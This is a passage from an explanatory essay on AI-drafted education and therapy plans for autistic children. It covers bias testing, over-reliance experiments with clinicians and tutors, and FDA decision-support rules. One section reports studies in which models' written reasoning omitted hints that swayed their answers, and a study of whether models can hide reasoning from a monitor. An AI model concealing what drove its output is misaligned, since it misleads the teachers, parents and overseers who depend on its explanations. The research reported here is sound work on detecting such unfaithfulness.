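1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 0.18

That gives a difference of 20 percentage points, with an interval from about 2 to 38. The interval excludes zero but is too wide to give a precise estimate of the difference. With 500 plans in each group, the margin of error falls below 6 points.

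The same arithmetic helps in assessing the companies' reply. If the real difference were 20 points, roughly four in ten tests with 50 plans per group would fail to reach statistical significance, so a company could run an honest test of that size and miss a large bias. It could also have tested a newer version of the model or counted different things as punitive. Chalkbeat reports the direction of the difference but no rates, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was or how easily chance could have produced it. The finding is a good reason to test these tools further, but it is not a settled measurement of either product.

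Foo Law Lab's examples of gender bias need similar caution. Given identical descriptions of an autistic boy and an autistic girl, MagicSchool credited only the boy with strengths in technology and science. The audit does not report how many runs it compared, and a tool whose output varies so much could produce this difference by chance. In another example, Playground IEP gave a non-binary pupil a history goal that mentioned non-binary people and a girl a goal about women in history, but gave a boy no such goal. Chance is a less likely explanation here, because only the non-binary pupil's plan mentioned non-binary people.

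A district running a counterfactual test should first decide what to count, such as whether the plan rewards good behaviour or removes the pupil from class. It should then run the original prompt in two large batches to see how much the counts differ when nothing has changed. After that, it can change one detail and run the prompt again. The people doing the counting should not know which version of the prompt produced which plan, because whether a plan is punitive is partly a matter of judgement.

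Some systems let staff turn off most of the randomness. A change in the plan then probably comes from the change in the prompt. But replacing "Annie" with "Emily" might also change the plan, so a tester would still need to try many names to show that the differences follow race.

Owen's teacher could also test a detail that should affect the plan by changing "two-word phrases" to "full sentences" and seeing whether the communication goal changes. If the goals stay much the same, the draft is based more on the word "autism" than on the details about Owen.

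An explanation of a single plan cannot reveal this bias. Suppose Lakeesha's plan leaves out positive reinforcement and her teacher asks the model why. It might well answer that aggression needs a quick, clear response. Annie's prompt described the same aggression, so the reason would apply equally to her. The bias in the invented tool is the difference between 20 and 40 per cent, and neither number can be found in Lakeesha's plan. Even someone who knew both numbers could not tell whether her name had affected her plan, because 40 of every 100 plans for Black-coded names lack reinforcement, and about 20 of those would probably have lacked it anyway.

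Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Chalkbeat that the problems became apparent only across a large sample. A teacher may write only one behaviour plan in a month, and she can examine it carefully and still find every sentence defensible. The vendor or the district has to do the testing, and she needs to know which details they varied, how many plans they generated and how large the differences were.

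### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

A model's written reasoning may not mention the name even when the name influenced the plan. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes an experiment in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so even a long and careful explanation may omit something that influenced the answer.

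Something similar could easily happen with Owen. His teacher's notes mention that his preschool plan had a still-hands goal. The model might repeat the goal and add that still hands will help him take part in group time. The draft would then present a goal taken from the old plan as a conclusion about what he needs.

Katie Matton and colleagues used counterfactual tests to check language models' explanations in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). They changed one idea at a time in a question, measured how much each change affected the model's answer, and compared the results with the ideas the model's explanation presented as important. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of a person's social group. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. In a behaviour plan, either kind of explanation could mislead parents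 and teachers about why the model made a recommendation.

Models can also be inconsistent even when the prompt contains no planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then reversed the question. Sometimes a model answered yes both times, with a plausible argument for each. The researchers found unfaithful patterns of this sort in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The rate depends heavily on the model and the test, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely contradicted itself here but usually failed to mention the hints in Chen's experiment.

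Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, because the model then has to write out the steps that produce the answer. In their experiments, models had difficulty hiding such steps from a monitor. The argument seems right for a long calculation but is less reassuring for an IEP, because a model can probably produce "asks for a break on 8 of 10 occasions" without working through anything about Owen. Reasons written after the goal are even less connected to how the model produced it.

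All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and none of the experiments involved education plans. A newer model's explanations might include more of what influenced its output. A school could check this for its own tool by deleting the stated reason from the information given to the model. For example, if the stated reason for Owen's card is that he screams when train play ends, the teacher or the vendor can remove that observation and generate 50 more plans. If the card appears just as often, the observation was not what produced it.

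### Citing the child's records

A teacher with thirty plans to write will not run 50 drafts of each. She can do something quicker if the software has to attach evidence from the child's file to every goal, with the date and the exact words. Her question is then whether Owen's records support the goal, and she can answer it without knowing anything about the inside of the model. An invented set of entries for Owen shows what this would catch:

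| Goal in the draft | Record cited | What his teacher finds |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the "more time" card when play ends | Behaviour log: "screamed when told to put trains away" | The log has the same entry on most days, so the goal has good support |
| Keeps hands still for ten minutes | Therapist's note: "flaps hands when excited" | The quotation is real, but it records no harm or distress |
| Tolerates loud noise for five minutes | None | Nobody has reported a problem with noise; the model probably inferred it from the diagnosis |
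| Joins a classmate's game for five minutes | Preschool report: "watches other children play" | The report is nine months old, so she should observe him again |

The third row shows the clearest gain. MagicSchool would have no entry to cite for the sensory problems it assumed, and a program can check that a quoted sentence is in the file. Citations could also discourage the automatic 80 per cent target, if the software has to show how often the child manages the skill now. Parents would benefit too, because they could dispute a specific record, such as the log of 14 September. Under federal rules, an IEP is already expected to start from the child's present performance, and a citation shows where the description of that performance came from.

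The automatic check can still miss a wrong citation. The still-hands row shows a typical error, in which a real quotation appears beside a goal that it does not justify. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested language models' citations of medical sources and found that, depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported by the sources they gave. Those models cited from the whole internet or only from memory. A child's file is much smaller, which should make errors rarer and easier to find, but someone still has to check the citations against it.

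A correct citation also doesn't show what produced the goal. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2025) examines systems that retrieve documents and cite them. A model may already have settled on its answer and then cite a document that happens to agree. In the paper's experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful in this sense. This is a failing when a reader wants to know how a draft was produced. It matters less for Owen, because the log entries about the trains support the card whether or not the model relied on them.

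The cited passages can also leave out evidence against a goal. Suppose Owen's mother wrote to the school that he flaps when he is happy and that trying to stop him makes him cry. A draft could cite the therapist's note accurately without mentioning her letter. Software can reduce this risk by searching separately for records that conflict with each goal, but the search will miss anything nobody wrote down and won't correct a biased file. If staff recorded every outburst by one pupil and overlooked the same behaviour in another, the first pupil's plan would have many accurate citations despite the bias in the records.

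The software can cite a child's records only if it is given them, which makes the privacy problem worse. Celeste protects her pupils by leaving out their names, but a file complete enough to cite from may contain identifying details on every page. CDT warns that a chatbot company can collect and probably store whatever a teacher enters. Products that a district has vetted are safer, though Ariana Aboulafia, who led CDT's report, told NPR that a data breach could still expose the data they hold. The school has to weigh that risk against the errors that citations would help it catch, and a district without a vetted product should not ask teachers to upload files.

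Coleman and Waterfield propose another record, of how the plan was written. Under their framework, teachers would tell parents and the rest of the IEP team that they used AI, mark which passages it generated and document their edits. This record would be faithful, as stated reasons often are not, because it would consist of actions that people took and the software logged. If the log shows that the still-hands goal was in the first draft and nobody edited it, Owen's parents will know to ask about it.

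Foo Law Lab suggests that the tools produce a bulleted outline instead of finished prose, so that a trained person has to consider each suggestion and write it up. This would take back some of the time teachers hoped to save by using AI, and a tired teacher could still pad out the bullets without much thought. But the outline would leave out the sentences that connect each goal to the child, so Owen's teacher would have to find a reason for "still hands, ten minutes" before she could write one.

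## Experiments on clinicians and teachers who were shown explanations

A list of similar children might help Owen's analyst reject a goal, and a bulleted outline might make his teacher think harder about one, but neither Kohli and colleagues nor the team at Forta tested their explanations on clinicians. Other researchers have run such tests, mostly on doctors who treat adults, and the explanations have often made little difference.

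In a typical experiment, clinicians read short descriptions of patients and make a decision about each one, sometimes with a computer's recommendation and sometimes with an explanation as well. The researchers often make some recommendations wrong on purpose to test for over-reliance, which means accepting a recommendation the clinician would have rejected on her own judgement.

### Choosing an antidepressant

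The experiment closest to choosing a child's therapy concerns depression, where several treatments may be reasonable and clinicians often have to choose by trial and error. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, 17 cases each. Five cases had no recommendation, and the other 12 had one presented as coming from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written these recommendations themselves and made a third of them poor. Five experts had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst), and each clinician's choice received the experts' most common score for that drug.

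Some recommendations had no explanation, and others had a placebo sentence saying that the advice was based on patients' diagnostic codes. Feature-based explanations listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. The last type gave relevant rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for a patient with insomnia.

| Explanation | Average score, correct recommendation | Average score, incorrect recommendation |
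|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without any advice. They scored lowest, at 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with a list of features, and this was the only combination that scored significantly below their unaided average. This doesn't show that the list caused the drop. They also scored lower, at 0.298, when wrong advice came with no explanation, and the difference between those two scores is within the margin of error.

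Good advice did not help much either. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 with advice, about the same as without it. They were also about as confident after wrong advice (3.62 out of 5) as with none (3.67), so an analyst probably can't count on feeling doubt when the software has misled her. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to be less accurate, and those who called themselves extremely familiar with it followed the advice in only 5 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for those who knew nothing about it.

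Jacobs and colleagues told the clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, to keep them from forming a general view of a model's reliability. This made the experiment better controlled but less like a clinic. Owen's analyst would use the same program for months and might learn where it tends to go wrong.

### Biased diagnoses and uncertain doses

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger trial, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. The researchers showed 457 hospital clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. The clinicians saw some AI predictions from an ordinary model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw an image-based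 explanation, meant to show which parts of the chest X-ray influenced the model.

The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time on their own. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The image explanations therefore recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A moderate benefit is still possible, but the explanations did not make the biased model safe to use. According to Jabbour, they failed because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model.

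Unlike the previous two experiments, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) involved a quantity comparable to weekly hours. It asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Experts disagree about the right doses, as they do about hours of ABA. For each patient, the doctors saw either no extra information, the doses their colleagues had chosen, a dose suggested by AI, or the AI's dose with a simple ranking of the features behind it.

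The AI's suggestion moved doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour on its own and 85 with an explanation, so the explanation added no influence. Doctors rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. Some complained that the listed features made no physiological sense. Because there was no agreed correct dose, the researchers could measure only how far the doctors moved. If Owen's analyst would have prescribed 12 hours, sees a recommendation of 20 and writes 16, a study like this would record the four-hour increase without showing whether it was good for him.

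### What counts as success

These experiments measured different things, and an explanation can do well on one measure while doing badly on another.

| Outcome | What it would mean for Owen's analyst |
|---|---|
| Trust | She says the software is dependable |
| Satisfaction | She says the explanation is clear or useful |
| Agreement | She accepts the recommendation |
| Accuracy | Her final decision is right |
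| Accuracy when the model is wrong | She catches the bad recommendation |

Trust and satisfaction are the easiest outcomes to measure because a questionnaire is enough. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules. Clinicians reported that all three increased their trust in the model and their understanding of it. In other studies, explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review that found such results when explanations were confusing or poorly matched to the task. However, lower trust may be appropriate if the explanation exposed a bad recommendation.

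Overall accuracy can mislead too. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation they acknowledge. An explanation that persuaded people to accept all advice would also have improved accuracy in this study. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues that researchers should measure performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust. For a treatment plan, I would give the most weight to the last row of the table, because catching bad recommendations is the main reason for having a reviewer.

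### The average gain from an explanation

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that gain came from the advice, because adding explanations to it improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person with advice alone about 52 or 53 times in 100.

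The true gain may be even smaller. It was 0.05 in the most carefully conducted studies, which could easily be chance, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk of bias. Feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly. The choice between showing Owen's analyst a ranking of features or three similar children therefore has to be based on something other than average accuracy, such as whether the explanation is faithful.

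*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding an explanation brought it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

A small average effect can result from larger effects in opposite directions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations changed performance, five found that they improved it, six found no effect and two found that they worsened it. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the advice was wrong, because they persuaded clinicians to accept it. In two others, explanations made clinicians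 trust wrong advice less.

### Doctors who consult a chatbot

Most of that research used systems that give a category or a probability. A language model gives advice in fluent prose, which is closer to what Owen's teacher sees. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the advice unaltered for half the doctors and planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases for the other half.

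Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 points, with an interval from about 8 to 20. If the errors did not affect scores in the three cases without them, they lowered scores in the flawed cases by an average of about 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups used it. The trial compared bad advice with good advice but had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

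The best recent result in favor of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

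Some of this gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 per cent when it didn't. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. But this also removed the cases where the advice could have made the most difference, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

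The list of five diagnoses worked surprisingly badly, given that it resembles the way doctors are taught to consider alternatives. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for a wrong plain diagnosis and 30 per cent for a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. These rates may not be fully comparable, because the first entry was wrong in seven of the 20 cases and the step-by-step answer in only four, and some of those errors may have been more plausible than others.

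Models newer than GPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o would probably have made fewer mistakes on these cases, but the trials still matter because they measure what doctors do when they are shown a mistake.

### Tutors, teachers and parents

An experiment in education found a similar problem with written reasons. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of ability. GPT-4 supplied a verdict, and the researchers arranged for it to be right on 16 of every 20 items. These are the tutors' results:

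| What the tutors saw | Correct overall | Mistakes on items the AI got wrong | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 52% | 6.7 |
| Verdict only | 70% | 66% | 5.9 |
| Verdict and written reasons | 73% | 75% | 10.3 |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 71% | 65% | 11.1 |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 73% | 72% | 11.9 |

Tutors with no AI got about half of the items in the third column wrong, so Chen and colleagues overstate the AI's effect when they call the mistakes in that column over-reliance. Seeing only the AI's verdict added about 14 mistakes per 100 of these items, and seeing written reasons as well added another 9. Across both groups of participants, the written reasons clearly increased these mistakes and the highlighting did not. Neither had a significant effect on overall accuracy, and both took extra time.

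The tutors' averages also show how written reasons could cause more mistakes without lowering overall accuracy. On the 16 items where the AI was right, they imply that accuracy rose from about 79 per cent with the verdict alone to about 84 per cent with reasons, a gain of 5 points. On the other four items it fell by 9. If w is the share of items on which the AI is wrong, gains and losses cancel when

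5 × (1 − w) = 9 × w

which gives w = 5/14, or about 36 per cent. The figures are rough, but they show how the same explanation could look helpful in one study and harmful in another where the advice was wrong more often. For weekly hours of ABA, nobody knows what w is.

The public did slightly better overall than the tutors (75 per cent against 71). The tutors resisted wrong advice more often but also overrode a good deal of correct advice. Their average age was 22, so the comparison may not generalise to a teacher with twenty years in special education.

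Other research with educators has mostly collected their opinions. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy had 56 teachers evaluate explanations that combined text and pictures, and interviewed 26 university professors about using explanations to design courses. Such studies can show what teachers consider clear or usable, but not whether a teacher who likes an explanation would notice that the prediction behind it was wrong.

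Most parents have no clinical training, but they know their child better than anyone. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied members of the public who used AI to understand radiology reports, and their answers were more accurate when the AI gave explanations. Explanations may also help parents understand an assessment full of technical terms. But the study measured accuracy by comparing the majority answer with an expert's, and no expert has a correct answer for Owen's parents, who have to decide whether 20 hours a week is worth what he would have to give up.

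### Why reasons can make bad advice more convincing

People may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which explained advice influenced people more than unexplained advice, but a good explanation influenced them no more than a poor one. In the radiology trial, too, whether the explanation was correct made little difference to the doctors' decisions.

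A list of features can also mislead because every item on it can be true while the recommendation is wrong. This may account for the low score in the antidepressant experiment. Suppose a system recommends 20 hours for Owen because he has six outbursts a day and a language score of 10. His analyst finds both numbers in his file and feels that she has checked the recommendation, but she has not checked whether they justify 20 hours.

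People also defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. An explanation can make checking easier by pointing to a particular log entry, or harder by adding three paragraphs to read. This might be why highlighting did less harm than written reasons in the tutoring experiment, since it kept the tutors looking at the original words.

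After a run of good advice, people can become less careful about checking it, even when it comes without explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists correct suggestions for ten mammograms and then wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

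In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations of correct advice left participants worse at the task when they later worked without help. A new teacher also learns from the AI-drafted plans she reads, and if they keep giving "typical of autism" as the reason for a goal, she may start to reason that way herself.

Whether explanations help may depend on whether people find out the right answer afterwards. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, but the interval for that estimate runs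 from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. A benefit from feedback is plausible because someone who sees both the reasons and the results can learn which reasons tend to accompany mistakes. But only ten of the studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those ten may have differed from the others in ways that explain the result.

### Tests of remedies

One remedy for over-reliance is to make reviewers decide before they see the advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment which found that prompting people to think for themselves in such ways can reduce it. However, Jackson and colleagues found one study that varied the order, and its clinicians performed better when they saw the advice first. They also cite two hospital trials, one of them on preventing blood clots in children and adolescents, in which clinicians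 rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement and patients' outcomes did not change.

Deciding before seeing the software's recommendation probably makes people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to benefit from good advice. That tradeoff seems reasonable for Owen's hours, since nobody has shown that the software's advice is good. Deciding first would also leave a record. If his analyst writes down 12 hours and changes it to 20 after seeing the recommendation, her supervisor can ask what persuaded her.

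The experiments offer only indirect support for showing evidence both for and against a recommendation. The rules of thumb in the antidepressant study included reasons to avoid a drug as well as reasons to choose it. Among clinicians given a wrong recommendation, those who also saw these rules scored highest, but the difference was not significant. In the radiology trial, each of the five diagnoses came with a reason in favour, but reasons for the other four are not the same as evidence against the first. Neither study tested a display that would suit Owen's still-hands goal, with the therapist's note about flapping beside the letter in which his mother says he flaps when he is happy.

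There is better evidence for telling people how reliable a particular answer is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a red, amber or green light based on the average judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

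This result is useful, but planted errors may be easier for other models to spot than the mistakes models make naturally. If all three had been trained on the same textbooks saying that autistic children have sensory problems, they might give a green light to a noise goal that Owen doesn't need. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. A green light also has risks. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnoses overall, but performance fell when the AI indicated high certainty.

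Rewording the advice is a simpler change. Another study in the same review found that clinicians agreed with advice more often when it was phrased as an instruction than as a neutral description of the situation. A screen could display "clinicians prescribed about 20 hours for children with similar records" instead of "recommended: 20 hours". The first wording is also more accurate for a model trained on prescriptions.

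The effect of giving reviewers more time, or fewer plans to review in an hour, is harder to assess. In the one study of time limits that Jackson and colleagues found, time pressure made clinicians' unaided diagnoses worse, but clinicians with AI relied on it and did as well as those who had no limit. AI can make up for a heavy caseload only while it is right, and a hurried reviewer will find it hard to notice when it is wrong. More time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will notice errors either, since the doctors in Pakistan had over twelve minutes for each case.

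### From adult patients to children's plans

People who use AI-generated plans for children very likely also tend to follow wrong advice. Psychiatrists, radiologists and tutors did so in the experiments, and there is no obvious reason why behaviour analysts or teachers would differ. The experiments don't show how large the effect would be for children's plans, because the researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong.

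Owen's analyst has watched him play, which also gives her an advantage over the doctors in these studies, who read a short account of a stranger. Jackson and colleagues report that clinicians who were less confident in their own decision were more likely to switch to the AI's, so knowing Owen well may make her harder to mislead. An insurer's reviewer who has never met Owen is in much the same position as those doctors, as is a kindergarten teacher who receives his file in August.

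Accuracy is much harder to define for a plan. Jacobs and colleagues could ask five experts which antidepressant was best, and a researcher could ask five behaviour analysts how many hours Owen should have. If they all shared CASP's view, they would say at least 30, but a panel persuaded by Sandbank's findings might say 15. A reviewer who accepted the AI's recommendation could then be accurate by one panel's standard and over-reliant by the other's. Such a study would measure agreement with its panel, which is useful only if the panel is right.

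Some parts of a plan have right answers. Researchers could plant an error, such as a noise-tolerance goal for a child with no record of trouble with noise or a dressing goal the child met months ago, and count how many reviewers notice. They could also ask reviewers to write down a number of hours before seeing the recommendation, then measure how much they change it. This doesn't require agreement on the ideal number. Neither method works for the still-hands goal, but researchers could count how many reviewers ask what it is for.

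The most worrying difference is slow feedback. In the typical study in Berger and colleagues' analysis, participants made 30 decisions in a single session. An analyst who supervises 12 children and reviews each child's hours every six months needs 15 months to see 30 results. She also never learns how Owen would have done with 10 hours instead of 20, and he will have grown older, changed classrooms and perhaps started speech therapy in the meantime. She has explanations but almost no usable feedback, and that combination was associated with the worst results in the re-analysis.

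Feedback on some goals comes much faster. Staff count Owen's outbursts every day, so his analyst and his teacher can see within a few weeks whether the "more time" card is working. If an explanation makes a prediction, such as fewer outbursts when train play ends, they can check it and may learn when to trust the software. They can't do this with a ranking of the reasons for 20 hours, because it doesn't predict anything they can check.

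Almost none of this research took place in ordinary practice. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 36 concerned diagnosis, only two took place in real clinical settings and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance. But an experiment on children's plans need not be expensive. Suppose 30 analysts each review ten invented plans, five with explanations and five without, and each plan contains one planted error. That gives 150 errors in each condition, about enough to detect a fall in the share of errors missed from 75 to 60 per cent. A somewhat larger group would allow for differences in how careful the analysts are. A software company could run this study before selling its product.

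## The US medical-device test of whether a clinician can check the basis

How much a company must tell Owen's analyst about its recommendation of 20 hours depends partly on whether its software is a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and can require a company to show that a device is safe and effective before selling it. Software that supports decisions about treating a disease or condition normally counts as a device, and this would include a program that recommends therapy hours for autistic children.

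In 2016 Congress removed some of this software from the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law-journal article, describes the change as an attempt to end confusion about which programs FDA could regulate. Software that advises on care is excluded only if it meets all four of these conditions:

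| Condition | What the company must intend the software to do |
|---|---|
| No images or signals | Work without analysing medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors |
| Medical information | Display, analyse or print information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines |
| Advice to a professional | Support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment |
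| Independent review | Let that professional review the basis of a recommendation herself, so that she does not rely primarily on it |

A company judges for itself whether its product qualifies, and FDA may later disagree. The conditions concern what the company intends, so software designed and labelled for independent review could still qualify even if an analyst in practice accepts every number on the screen.

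### What FDA expects a company to show

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions. The guidance is not binding, and a company may enable independent review in another way. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. It also recommends listing the inputs and explaining in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be.

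The company should also describe how it developed and tested the algorithm. It should name the general approach, such as a set of guidelines, an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning. It should describe the data well enough for a clinician to judge whether the patients in it resemble her own, report the validation results, and identify any groups for whom the software is untested or unreliable. The output should give the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected values. FDA expects this information even when the model is complex or a trade secret, and wants the most useful parts shown first to avoid overwhelming the reader.

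The guidance gives examples of software that would pass or fail. A tool that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies can pass if it supplies the full reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient. A similar tool for ranking depression treatments fails because it leaves out the full reports and does not identify the best-matching studies. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram also fails. It was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but the clinician cannot see exactly which inputs it used, how the cases were distributed or which variables most influenced the result.

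The FDA treats urgent decisions as unsuitable for independent review, because a hurried clinician cannot weigh other information and is more likely to defer to the software. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for this. In its *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), the Senate HELP Committee asked what evidence the agency had reviewed on the problem. Researchers have since produced much more evidence, some of it from doctors who were not rushed. Choosing Owen's hours is not urgent either, but that alone gives little protection against deferring to the software.

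### The 2026 revision and what followed

FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace the 2022 version, then reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. Critics had complained that the earlier version imposed limits Congress had not written into the law. These critics included the senator who now chairs the health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

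The main change is that FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. The software is still a device, because FDA holds that a specific treatment output or directive is not a "recommendation" in the sense of the Act. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that, after the revision, urgency no longer counts against software under the advice condition but still does under the independent-review condition.

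Lawyers disagree about how much FDA's updates matter. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them "incremental". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) consider them more than minor and find it unusual that FDA made them without seeking public comment. The change could be large for a company selling an hours recommender, because such a tool usually gives one number.

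In August, FDA (2026) asked for feedback on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's plan to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, but asks FDA not to extend the framework to software that falls outside the definition of a device. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that FDA received hundreds of comments, and Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. FDA can reinterpret the four conditions, but only Congress can change them.

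### Software for parents

The exclusion covers only advice to a health care professional. FDA therefore classes software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, even if it explains them well. Congress seems to have assumed that a professional can check a recommendation against her training and other cases, while a parent would have to take it on trust. That is reasonable when the question is whether 20 hours works better than 10, but less convincing when the question is whether Owen can cope with 20 hours, because his parents can judge that better than anyone.

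Whether the software is a device can depend on who the chart is meant for. If Owen's analyst uses the tool and then discusses the result with his parents, she is still the intended user. FDA gives the example of a transplant-risk calculator that supports shared decisions with patients after a professional has reviewed its output. If the company sends the chart directly to Owen's parents with a suggested number of hours, it is giving treatment advice to caregivers, and the software is a device. FDA may still not have examined it, because the agency has separate policies under which it leaves some lower-risk devices alone.

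Teachers are not health care professionals either, but a tool that drafts IEPs usually has an educational purpose, so it is probably not a device. A product sold as an ADHD treatment that teachers deliver in class would be harder to classify.

### An hours recommender with a SHAP chart

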